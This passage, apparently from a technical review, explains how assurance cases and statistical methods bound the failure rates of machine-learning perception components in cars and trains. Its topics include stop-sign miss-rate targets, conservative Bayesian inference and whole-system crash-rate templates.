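In 2021 the Fraunhofer group proposed an assurance case that splits near the top into two claims. The first is that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, meaning that any further measure would cost too much for the safety it adds. The second is that the component meets a numerical target at a stated level of confidence.

Developers remove faults when they choose a network, train it, study its errors and train it again, but this does not tell them how often the remaining faults will become active in use. This work therefore supports only the claim about practicable effort. Evidence for the numerical claim comes from the specification, testing and checks that run during operation. Most of the requirements that Schnitzer and colleagues wrote for the track detector probably belong under practicable effort.

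A component can satisfy either of these claims without satisfying the other. A recogniser may be as good as current technology reasonably allows and still miss one stop sign in 200, which is probably too many for a car that has to stop by itself. A target can also be so lenient that a careless team meets it. Kläs and colleagues describe a device that warns of operator errors whose risk is so low that nobody had addressed them before. Even a device that often fails to sound is better than none, so its target would be easy to meet, and the developers would have to improve it further only because of their duty to do what is practicable.

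That duty is hard to define precisely. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a report from the German ExamAI project, considers extending the tables in safety standards, which prescribe measures for each integrity level, to cover AI. But it points out that safety standards define no metrics for effectiveness, and without them a developer can hardly judge whether one more measure is worth its cost.

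### The stop-sign calculation

In the worked example, the car must stop at every intersection that has a stop sign. The recogniser fails dangerously when it reports no sign where there is one and does not mark the answer as doubtful. For illustration, Kläs and colleagues set the target probability of this failure at 0.002 and ask for 99.99% confidence that the true probability is no higher.

They begin with testing alone and assume that the car never leaves its operating domain, which is public roads in Germany, that the test images fairly represent the stop signs there, and that every label is correct. The test needs only images with a stop sign, since false alarms are not the failure being measured. With 100,000 images, a recogniser with a miss rate of exactly 0.002 would miss about 200 signs, and the chance of its missing fewer than 149 is about 1 in 10,000. So the developers may claim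 that the recogniser meets the target if they count fewer than 149 misses.

Because of this margin, the test can also fail components that meet the target. A recogniser with a true miss rate of 0.0015 meets the target but would fail about half the time, since its expected number of misses is 150. One with a rate of 0.001 would almost always pass. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore has the test planner limit both the chance of passing a bad component and the chance of failing a good one, for a system whose true failure probability is expected to be about half the permitted level.

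Now let the car sometimes leave the operating domain. It may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Write *o* for the share of demands outside the domain and *m* for the upper bound on the miss rate that the developers obtain from testing. Nobody can test representatively on everything outside the domain, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the recogniser always fails there. The requirement becomes

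*m*(1 − *o*) + *o* ≤ 0.002.

They set *o* at 0.0005, which leaves 0.0015 for misses inside the domain. Dividing that by 0.9995 hardly changes it, so *m* can be at most about 0.0015.

Run-time detection gives some of this back. Developers can add software that estimates, for each image, how uncertain the recogniser's answer is, and flags the doubtful ones. The car can then slow down, hand over to the driver or use a less capable but proven algorithm. Suppose the developers try the detector on about 200 misses and it flags 85, or 42.5%. A sample of 200 is small, and at 99.99% confidence they can claim only that it flags about 30%. With *d* for this share, the requirement is

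*m*(1 − *o*)(1 − *d*) + *o* ≤ 0.002,

and *m* may rise to about 0.0021.

The car can also check its location. Suppose half of the demands outside the domain occur because the car is abroad, and satellite positioning detects 99% of these. The check then catches a share *g* = 0.495 of all demands outside the domain. The last term shrinks to *o*(1 − *g*), and *m* may be about 0.0025.

Finally, some test labels are wrong. Kläs and colleagues cautiously assume that every wrong label hides a miss. If the share of wrong labels is 0.001, the true miss rate could be 0.001 higher than the measured one, so they subtract 0.001 from every allowance.

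| What the calculation includes | Highest permitted *m* | With 0.001 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the domain as well | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Run-time detection of misses as well | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Location check as well | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

These limits apply to the upper confidence bound, so the observed miss rates must be lower still. In the basic case, allowing for label errors lowers the number of permitted misses from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64. If the component is used outside the domain without run-time checks, the same statistics would allow only about 25 misses in 100,000 images.

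The group did this because existing assurance arguments covered most of these factors only qualitatively, if at all. Developers who count only test results may have to abandon a component that would be acceptable with run-time checks, or may overrate a component because they ignored bad labels.

### How well the derivation holds up

Kläs and colleagues make a small algebraic error by writing 1 − *o* − *d* instead of (1 − *o*)(1 − *d*). This slightly favours the developer because it gives the detector credit for misses outside the domain that the formula has not counted. With their numbers, the error changes the result by about three in ten million. More noticeably, their invented figures, taken together, do not describe a component that passes. Two hundred misses in 100,000 images would give an upper bound of about 0.0026, which exceeds even the most generous allowance in the table. The figures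 illustrate the method and are not evidence that a real recogniser met the target.

The domain figure is the weakest of the inputs. Kläs and colleagues would base it on records of where vehicles have driven, recorded images and how often signs have changed. They concede that developers usually cannot derive it from statistics alone, and they ask experts to be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence. It is hard to see how anyone could check whether an estimate is pessimistic enough. An expert who is right 99.99% of the time is wrong once in 10,000 judgements, and nobody has a record of that many similar judgements. Without run-time checks, the permitted *m* would fall from 0.0015 to 0.001 if *o* were in fact 0.001, and to zero if *o* were 0.002. The test results would be the same in each case, because all the test images come from inside the domain.

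Kläs and colleagues also treat *o* as growing over time, as new buildings, vehicles and sign designs appear. A component that meets its target at launch may therefore stop meeting it even if its software does not change.

The assumption of certain failure outside the domain is pessimistic, since a recogniser trained in Germany would presumably recognise many stop signs in France. There is no good way to choose a lower figure without test data from outside the domain, but the assumption means that better training can never bring the total below *o*(1 − *g*). With a target of 0.0001, the level 4 limit in Braband and Schäbe's paper, the 0.0005 from outside the domain would be five times the target and the label errors alone would be ten times the target, so even a perfect recogniser could not pass. The method therefore looks workable for targets of around one in a thousand, but much less so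 for the targets that safety engineers set for the most critical functions.

The formula also combines two bounds that each hold with 99.99% confidence, one on the miss rate and one on the detector's success, and Kläs and colleagues claim the same confidence for the result. Betschinske and colleagues cite a more careful rule from ISO 21448, which adds up the permitted errors, so that two bounds at 99.99% guarantee only 99.98% together. If the domain figure and the label-error rate each had a bound of the same quality, the guarantee would be 99.96%. Requiring slightly more confidence in each bound would easily fix this. The problem would matter more at ordinary confidence levels, since four bounds at 95% guarantee only 80%.

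The formula does not penalise false alarms from run-time detection. A detector that flagged every image would catch every miss but make the recogniser useless. The developers would need a separate limit on false alarms, particularly if the car brakes in response. The calculation also assumes that the detector flags 30% of the misses that wrong labels conceal, although nobody can have measured the detection rate on those misses. Images that are hard for people to label may also be hard for the detector.

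Kläs and colleagues consider it questionable to assign a number in the argument to statistical methods that compare live images with the training data and raise an alarm when they differ too much. They recommend using these detectors, which supplement the location check, as a last line of defence. To measure how often a detector notices that the car has left its domain, developers would need a representative sample of everything outside it, but they have examples only from inside. They can measure false alarms and compare one detector with another, but they cannot obtain an absolute detection rate. The location check is different because crossing a border is a well-defined event, although its contribution still depends on the estimate that half of all demands outside the domain occur abroad.

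### What 0.002 means on the road

The figure of 0.002 applies to a single demand. To turn it into a rate, an engineer has to know how often demands arise. ISO 21448 contains a suitable formula, as Betschinske and colleagues explain: the expected rate of a hazardous behaviour is the frequency of the triggering condition multiplied by the probability of the behaviour when that condition occurs. If a car meets ten stop signs a day, then

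10 per day × 0.002 = 0.02 per day,

or one unflagged miss every fifty days. In a fleet of 100,000 such cars there would be 2,000 a day.

This treats each sign as one decision, but the test counts images, and a car approaching an intersection takes many images of the same sign. As with the train's camera, the next image may correct a miss or repeat it. The rate per sign could therefore be well below 0.002 or close to it, and an image-based test cannot show which of these is true.

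One miss in fifty days is also not a probability of harm. Kläs and colleagues remark that not every miss leads to a hazard, because the car may combine several sources of information, such as a map that shows the stop sign. If the car does drive through, the other road may be empty, or another driver may brake in time. The 0.002 is only the miss rate, and a calculation like the one for the train also needs the other factors.

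### Work since 2022

Kläs and colleagues planned to try their structure on several real applications. A follow-up paper, *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), presents pyAC, a software tool that lets data scientists build parts of an assurance case in the programming environment they already use. In its example, which again concerns traffic signs, an algorithm picks out images whose labels look wrong, and people check and correct the labels.

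This work belongs to the branch about practicable effort. The example does not estimate how many wrong labels remain, which the 2022 formula requires, or calculate a failure probability. In 2022 the group had argued that for most real projects, cleaning the data until the remaining errors no longer mattered would take far more effort than is reasonable. Jöckel and colleagues' description of how test data should be managed includes a step for estimating the remaining weak points, but they illustrate only the cleaning.

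Other researchers have concentrated on estimates that change while the system is running. A single miss rate is an average over conditions, so it can hide worse performance in some of them. In an invented example, a recogniser that misses 0.001 of signs in clear weather and 0.011 in fog has an average miss rate of 0.002 if a tenth of the signs appear in fog. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, address this problem for a car that parks itself. They build a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, that combines uncertainty about the model, the data and the surroundings. During operation, the car feeds in measurements of conditions such as fog and lighting, and the network returns an estimate of how likely the object detector is to behave correctly, together with a variance. *CUBICS*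 (2026), from a German research project on AI engineering, also concerns performance estimates that depend on the situation.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) goes further than the Fraunhofer group was willing to. It connects a Bayesian network to SafeML, a method that detects when live data have drifted away from the training data, and applies the combination to vehicles driving in a platoon. Kläs and colleagues gave SafeML as their example of a detector for conditions outside the domain, and their objection seems to apply here too. A measured drift shows that the inputs have changed, but turning it into a failure probability requires knowing how often the model fails after a drift of that size, and there are no data on this for conditions that nobody has sampled.

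The treatment of imperfect test data has also changed. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts from the test results of a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The method converts these counts into three numbers that sum to one: 0.9558 for belief that the detector performs as claimed, 0.0434 for disbelief and 0.0008 for uncertainty. The uncertainty is small because the sample is large. Doubtful labels make even a large sample less trustworthy, so the method adds uncertainty for the quality of the data. Kläs and colleagues would have added the measured share of wrong labels to the miss rate, which keeps the result a failure probability. This method instead increases the uncertainty about the claim, by an amount that depends partly on a judgement of how well the data are known.

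## The view that confidence in an argument can be turned into a bound on failure

Airliners rely on software that nobody has tested for long enough to measure its failure rate. Regulators approve it largely because reviewers have thoroughly checked its requirements, design and code, and evidently believe that software checked this way is unlikely to cause a crash. If that belief is reasonable, it should be possible to explain how the checks justify a low probability of a crash. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop and others at City, University of London have worked on this problem for decades, partly with John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California.

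*Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes two extreme camps in the debate over critical software. One accepts a reliability claim only if realistic testing or operation supports it statistically, while the other wants convincing signs that the software has no faults. The City group's theory combines the two kinds of evidence.

### Software that may have no faults

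DO-178C, the current version of the aviation guidance, sets 26 objectives for software at level D and 71 at level A, the strictest. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) ask what the extra work makes people more confident of, since reviewers don't expect to find faults at this stage, and finding one would cast doubt on the whole development process. They propose that the work raises confidence that the software has no faults, or at least none that could cause a failure of the severity in question.

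Write *q* for the probability that the software is fault-free, and *f* for the probability that it fails on a random demand if it does have faults. Fault-free software never fails, so

failure probability = (1 − *q*) × *f*.

The chance of surviving *n* independent demands without a failure is

*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose a program has a 99% chance of being fault-free (*q* = 0.99) and, if it does have faults, fails on average once in 1,000 demands (*f* = 0.001). Its probability of failure on any one demand is then 10⁻⁵, and its chance of surviving a million demands is 99%. A program that definitely has faults and fails on average once in 100,000 demands has the same failure probability per demand, but its chance of surviving a million demands is only about 1 in 22,000.

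The first term, *q*, does not shrink as *n* grows. This matters for aircraft because the requirement is that no catastrophic failure be expected in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. When Rushby and colleagues wrote, the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million flights, but they estimated perhaps a thousand test flights before certification.

The second term depends on *f*, which nobody knows. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, dealt with this by using the worst case, the value of *f* that makes future survival least likely after a given run of successes. If *q* is 0.9 and the first 1,000 flights pass without a failure, the chance of getting through the next 1,000 is at least 97%. For the next 10 million flights, this lower bound drops to about 90%, the value of *q*.

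Rushby and colleagues think this explains how certification works in practice. On their account, a regulator at first needs confidence only about the first few months of service, when few aircraft of the new type are flying. Experience from those months then provides evidence about the next few, when the fleet is larger. The explanation is plausible, but in 2014 it was still a hypothesis. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers what values of *q* they would assign to software that had met particular objectives, but had no answers yet.

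### Software that certainly has faults

The formula does not help with an image classifier that has made errors in testing. SMIRK's network, for example, missed 3.2% of the pedestrians within 50 m, so anyone who has read its test report knows that *q* is zero, and more reviewing cannot raise it. The failure probability is then *f*, the unknown that the assessor wanted to find, and the chance of surviving *n* demands falls towards zero as *n* grows.

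The assessor could instead count only faults that can lead to harm. A train as a whole might have no such faults if a simple conventional system caught every dangerous miss by the camera. But *q* would then describe the train including that system, and the assessor would still have no figure for the camera alone.

For the classifier itself, the theory replaces the belief in perfection with the weaker belief that the failure probability is likely to be below some small value. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) showed how to combine such a belief with evidence of successful operation. The method became known as conservative Bayesian inference.

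In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible value of an unknown quantity is, and updates it with test results. A complete prior for a failure probability would cover every value from 0 to 1, but experts find it hard to give even one or two points on such a curve. Analysts often choose a mathematically convenient curve to supply the rest, which adds assumptions that nobody has justified. If the test produces few or no failures, those assumptions can strongly affect the result.

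In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000". Infinitely many complete priors fit this statement, and the analyst uses the one that gives the least favourable answer when combined with the test results.

### A worked example

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a detector's failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵. The detector then handles 10,000 independent demands, in the same proportions as in real use, without a failure. How sure can the assessor now be that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴?

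The most pessimistic prior here has only two values. It puts the 90% at exactly 10⁻⁵, because a better detector would be more likely to pass, so the clean result would support it more strongly. It puts the remaining 10% just above 10⁻⁴, where the test is least able to rule it out, because a much worse detector would probably have failed during the test.

A detector at 10⁻⁵ passes 10,000 demands with probability (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. At 10⁻⁴, the probability is about 0.368. Bayes' theorem gives

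(0.9 × 0.905) ÷ (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 0.957,

or about 96% confidence. The test alone gives 63%, which is the chance that a detector at 10⁻⁴ would have failed at least once in 10,000 demands.

Most of the 96% comes from the prior. The assessor was already 90% sure of 10⁻⁵, and so at least 90% sure of 10⁻⁴, before the test began. The 10,000 demands cut the doubt from 10% to 4.3%. The same calculation with other priors and a longer test gives these confidence levels for 10⁻⁴:

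| Prior confidence in 10⁻⁵ | After 10,000 clean demands | After 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 91% |
| 50% | 71% | 98.9% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.9% |
| None stated, test alone | 63% | 99.3% |

An assessor who has little faith in the detector ends up with lower confidence than the test alone would give, so the method doesn't always favour the developer. Longer tests reduce the influence of the prior. But no test, however long, can support a bound below 10⁻⁵, because the assessor has stated no belief about smaller values and the pessimistic prior assigns them no probability.

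### The price of doubt

An assessor may have an argument but no operating record. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, asked what failure probability such a person has to accept. Let *y* be the claimed bound and *x* the assessor's doubt about it. The worst case is like the one behind Braband and Schäbe's sum: the failure probability is exactly *y* if the claim is true, and the system fails on every demand if it is false. The overall failure probability is then

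(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

If an expert is 95% sure that a system's failure probability is at most 10⁻⁹, the resulting bound on the probability of failure is about 0.05. Nearly all of that comes from the chance that the claim is wrong, so strengthening the claim to 10⁻¹² would make practically no difference. To treat the failure probability as 10⁻³, an expert who believes in a bound of 10⁻⁴ has to be 99.91% sure of it. For a requirement of 10⁻⁵, the confidence would have to exceed 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that a real expert would ever claim so much confidence, or that anyone would believe it.

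It is very cautious to assume that a system will always fail if its safety claim is false. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, instead let the assessor set an upper limit on the probability of failure. If the assessor is 99% confident that this probability is at most 10⁻⁹ and certain that it is no worse than 10⁻³, the worst case is about 10⁻⁵, which is still ten thousand times the claimed bound.

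Successful operation quickly removes much of this pessimism, because a system that always fails would fail on the first demand. In an example from Bishop and colleagues' 2011 paper, an expert is 99% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.0005. From that belief alone, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is 0.0105, but it falls to 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure.

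For the detector in the worked example, the worst case is about 0.1 before the test and about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ after it. The second figure already includes the assessor's doubt, so an engineer could use it as the miss rate in a calculation like the one for the train. Putting the final 96% confidence and the 10⁻⁴ bound into the doubt formula gives 0.043, about three thousand times as much, because the formula does not account for the test, which has nearly ruled out very bad detectors.

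The analyst must also find the worst case for the quantity that the decision depends on. The prior that gives the highest average failure probability generally differs from the one that gives the lowest confidence in a bound. An analyst who uses the first prior to calculate confidence in a bound may think the result is conservative when it is too optimistic. In the detector example, this mistake would give a confidence of 96.2% instead of 95.7%, which is harmless, but the error can be larger.

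### Why statistical confidence is not a belief of this kind

Kläs and colleagues wanted 99.99% confidence that the stop-sign recogniser's miss rate was at most 0.002. The remaining 0.01% means that if the miss rate were above 0.002, a result as good as the one observed would occur at most once in 10,000 tests. In the doubt formula, *x* is the probability that the miss rate is above 0.002, given the result, so the 0.01% should not be used as *x*.

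Suppose that 1,000 detectors take a test at the 95% level, and that 100 are far better than the limit and 900 are slightly worse. Nearly all of the good ones pass, and so do 5% of the others, which is 45. A detector that passes therefore has a 69% chance of meeting the limit. If 900 of the detectors had been good and 100 slightly worse than the limit, the chance would be over 99% with the same test and confidence level.

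The two kinds of confidence can agree numerically. An assessor who starts with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gets almost exactly the same figure from a failure-free test as the test gives without a prior. For example, 4,602 clean demands give 99% confidence either way that the failure probability is below 10⁻³, as long as the tests represent real use and the testers notice every failure. But the uniform prior is an odd belief to hold about a safety system, because it means being 99.9% sure, before testing, that the system fails more often than once in 1,000 demands.

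### Self-driving cars

Such methods originally assumed that testing would produce no failures, an assumption that suited nuclear protection systems. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended the methods to systems that sometimes fail and applied them to fatal accidents. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) expanded that study.

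This example uses the same data as a widely cited RAND Corporation study. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A hypothetical company sets out to build a car 100 times safer and is 90% sure, before road testing, that it has succeeded. It then needs 69 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If the company is only 10% sure, it needs 476 million. RAND's method, which uses no prior, requires 275 million. The two methods require the same mileage when prior confidence is about 50%.

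The next table includes cases with deaths during testing. The Jeffreys prior is a standard default that gives extra weight to values near 0 and 1. The figure of 176 million miles for this prior follows from the same formulas, and the other figures come from Zhao and colleagues.

| Prior | No deaths; at most 1.09 per 100 million miles | One death; at most 0.412 | 43 deaths; at most 0.872 |
|---|---|---|---|
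| Uniform | 275 million miles | 1.15 billion | 6.40 billion |
| Jeffreys | 176 million | 0.95 billion | 6.33 billion |
| 90% sure of the goal, otherwise pessimistic | 69 million | 3.88 billion | 78.9 billion |

The strong prior removes most of the required mileage if nobody dies, but a single death makes it the most demanding of the three. This is because Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since a tyre or an engine might fail on a motorway. After a death, the least favourable prior puts the company's 90% belief at this limit. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone within a few billion miles, so the death is strong evidence that the car missed its goal. If the assumed limit were one death in 10¹² miles, the requirement after one death would fall from 3.9 to about 2.2 billion miles. It is hard to see what evidence could settle which limit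 is right, so the figures for tests with deaths are less useful than those for tests without deaths.

Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles by the time of the 2020 paper, so even 69 million miles was a large requirement. The method is more practical for less ambitious targets, such as those for farm vehicles in restricted areas. With 90% prior confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per mile, about 830 failure-free miles give 95% confidence in a rate of 10⁻³, compared with about 3,000 miles without a prior. All these figures assume that each mile is an independent trial with the same risk, and correlated tests would weaken them.

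### New software and new roads

Zhao and colleagues apply road-test results to an updated car by adding a second belief, that the new version is no worse than the old one. The same mathematics works when a car moves from one city to another.

Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million miles without a death. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving to make the same claim. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles, and if it is 80% sure, about 170 million more, which exceeds the original test. The extra driving is needed because the company is less confident that the update did no harm than it is in the old version's safety.

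At 80%, an extremely long clean record for the old version eventually makes the new version harder to approve. As the record grows, it becomes more likely that the old version was close to perfect. The pessimistic prior ties that possibility to the new version being worse, so doubt about the new version grows too. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. The mathematics is consistent, but a regulator would probably want to question the prior before counting an excellent record against a company.

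A falling rate of disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the car, is weak evidence that an update is safe. Drivers sometimes intervene without need and sometimes miss real danger, and they may pay less attention as the car improves. Even if the rate has fallen over many updates, the latest one could have made the car more dangerous. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) examines related claims that engineers use in certification, such as "proven in use" and "globally at least equivalent".

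### The extension of November 2025

A railway may care less about a bound on the failure probability than about whether the detector will work without failure next month. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the lowest chance of handling the next *m* demands without a failure, after a test with *k* successes and *r* failures. The assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into any number of intervals and states how likely the failure probability is to lie in each. The paper's theorem determines where within each interval that likelihood is located in the pessimistic prior. Researchers had previously solved such problems case by case.

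If the test includes any failures, the assessor has to use at least three intervals. With two, the guaranteed chance of success on the next demand is zero, however many successes there were. The pessimistic prior puts the belief in the lower interval at a failure probability of exactly 0, which the failure has disproved, and the rest near 1, where the next demand will almost certainly fail. To get a useful answer, the assessor needs grounds for saying that the software is very reliable but imperfect. That describes a good image classifier fairly well, but someone still has to justify the claim.

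Salako and Muhammad compare a complete uniform prior with a pessimistic one that matches it only in the probabilities of three intervals, with boundaries at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The table gives the total number of demands needed for a 99% chance of handling the next 46.

| Failures in the test | Uniform prior | Pessimistic prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

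The two priors express the same belief about the three intervals, so the difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads belief within them. In the first row, assuming this smooth shape takes the place of about 42,000 successful tests, although nobody has given a reason for the assumption.

Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that when a system fails during a demonstration and the fault is fixed, it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix made no difference than to restart the count at zero.

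### Whether the prior is a guess

The result in the detector example depends on the assessor's 90% figure, which a sceptic may say is made up. Defenders of the method reply that the assessor has to state only this one part of the prior, that anyone can see and dispute it, and that the analyst fills in the rest with the assumptions least favourable to the developer. A regulator who accepts an argument as "sufficient" also relies on a belief about failures, but nobody can check how strong that belief is or test what follows from it.

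The licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s shows the benefit of stating the figure. As Bishop and colleagues recount, the software in the main protection system was supposed to have a failure probability no worse than 10⁻⁴, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. Regulators accepted the weaker figure based on the development process and analysis of the code. Later, extensive testing under representative conditions supported 10⁻³ with high confidence. The case is encouraging, but it is only one case, and nobody had recorded how confident the assessors were in either figure or how confident they needed to be.

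The reply works well for the parts of the prior that the assessor left unstated, but it doesn't justify the 90%. If 50% were a fairer figure, the same 10,000 demands would support 71% confidence instead of 96%. Salako and Muhammad stress that the conservatism is relative to the stated beliefs, so an overconfident assessor can still get an overconfident result.

Experts can also differ widely over the same evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues gave twelve experts a description of a safety function based on a nuclear case study, then gave them more information and let them discuss it. Three remained doubtful and estimated a very high failure rate. The rest were about 90% confident that the system met integrity level 2, which for on-demand functions means a failure probability of at most 0.01. But the average failure probability implied by their answers was about 0.01, at the limit for that level,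 because a small chance of a much worse system raises the average. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest heavily discounting claims based mainly on compliance with a process, for example by two integrity levels.

A better basis for the 90% would be a track record. If 100 systems had passed the same checks and 90 had later turned out to meet the bound, 90% would be a reasonable starting figure for the next similar system. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call for data on how often safety claims have been wrong and by how much, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong they can be. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini said that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are "so often wrong". Such a record can hardly exist yet for a train's obstacle detector, because railways have so far kept AI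 out of safety-critical functions. Deriving the figure from the structure of the argument is a separate problem. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats probabilistic assessment as one of four perspectives on confidence, alongside logical soundness, dialectical examination and residual risks.

A test of 10,000 representative demands would usually distinguish the two detectors, even though their files are identical. The weaker detector, which misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing the test without a miss, while the stronger one, which misses 1 in 100,000, has about a 90% chance. The prior then affects how much an assessor may conclude from a test with no misses.

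Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the strong prior for a self-driving car mainly on simpler safety subsystems rather than on its learned software. These subsystems can bring the car to a safe stop without using machine learning, and engineers can verify them by conventional methods. The 90% is then largely a belief about the equipment around the learned component.

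## The view that the probability belongs to the whole system

The equipment around a learned component can prevent an injury or help to cause one. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona hit and killed a woman walking with a bicycle. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its software kept changing her classification between vehicle, "other", bicycle and unknown as it switched from one sensor to another, so the tracking software never determined where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, attribute this to a particularly poor method of merging sensor readings. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether its sensors detected the pedestrian.

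On the fourth view, harm is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, so an argument about one component can only be part of the case. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish component failures from system failures, in which parts that each work as required interact in unforeseen ways. They count the crash of Air France 447 and the accident at Three Mile Island as system failures. They also think that current AI is unreliable enough to be a significant source of component failures, so the component argument is still necessary on the whole-system view. The York group behind AMLAS takes a similar position in its BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded), a pattern for whole-system safety cases.

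### How the component's case joins the system's

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) sets out the steps by which a weakness in a trained model can lead to unsafe behaviour. As in the earlier example of a detector trained on too few pictures of snow, the weakness causes an error only when an input triggers it. Later software may catch the error with a plausibility check or a redundant calculation, but if it doesn't, the vehicle may do something unsafe. Better data can remove the weakness and better checks can stop the error, but how often the trigger occurs depends on the vehicle's surroundings.

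Burton states a component's safety requirement as a contract under which the output must satisfy certain guarantees whenever the inputs satisfy certain assumptions. Nobody can prove that the contract holds for every image a camera might take, so he asks that the guarantees hold with at least a minimum probability under the operational profile. Developers can only estimate that probability from a sample. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) call the unknown difference between the estimated and actual failure rates the "assurance gap".

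A confidence interval covers the part of this gap that comes from having too few images, but not doubt about whether the images were the right ones or whether the developers understood the road well enough to know what to sample. Burton and Herd argue that the deeper such doubts are, the harder they are to quantify, and that the deepest can only be judged qualitatively. They conclude that a robust case needs qualitative arguments as well as quantitative evidence, and that developers must keep refining it after deployment. This seems right, but it means that the final figure always depends partly on unquantified judgements.

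For a driverless car that has to stop behind a stationary car, the two cases could fit together like this:

1. Safety engineers analyse the vehicle and identify a hazard, which is that it stops braking while a stationary car is ahead.
2. They write a requirement for the vehicle, such as stopping 4 m short of the obstacle.
3. They allocate part of the requirement to each subsystem. The detector's part limits how often it may lose the car ahead during one approach.
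4. The detector's developers hand back a claim about its miss rate, with the assumptions on which the claim depends, such as daylight, dry weather and a top speed of 40 km/h.
5. The engineers responsible for the vehicle show that each assumption holds, or make it hold, for example by keeping the car parked when it rains.

### From a missed car to a crash

The third step needs a way to convert a limit on crashes into a limit on misses. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) criticize earlier work for omitting this conversion. They cite a published template with two sample claims, one that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and another that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The template does not explain how the second figure affects the first.

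Their own template starts from a hazardous situation and the pattern of perception errors that would turn it into a crash. For each such pair,

crash probability = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate.

Exposure is how often the situation occurs. The misperception rate is the chance that the harmful pattern of errors occurs in that situation, and the crash rate is the chance that a crash follows. Engineers add up the results for all the pairs, plus a residual term for crashes that no pair covers.

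Salay and colleagues tried this on a detector that finds cars in laser scans, using recordings made in and around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight. The vehicle takes ten scans, or frames, a second. Its software keeps tracking a car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. They found from physics and simulation that the shortest dangerous interruption in braking is 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The detector therefore has to miss the car at least 14 times during an approach of at most 55 frames to cause a dangerous interruption.

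| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed it | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on that rate, at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting bound on 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper bound on how common such scenes are | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two kinds of scene gives a misperception rate of at most 0.0001 per approach. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection, intersections 500 m apart, and a crash whenever the harmful pattern occurs. The crash rate is then at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, or about 0.008 per hour, which is one crash in roughly 126 hours of driving. This is an upper bound based on a small test, though an actual crash rate that high would be unacceptable for a taxi.

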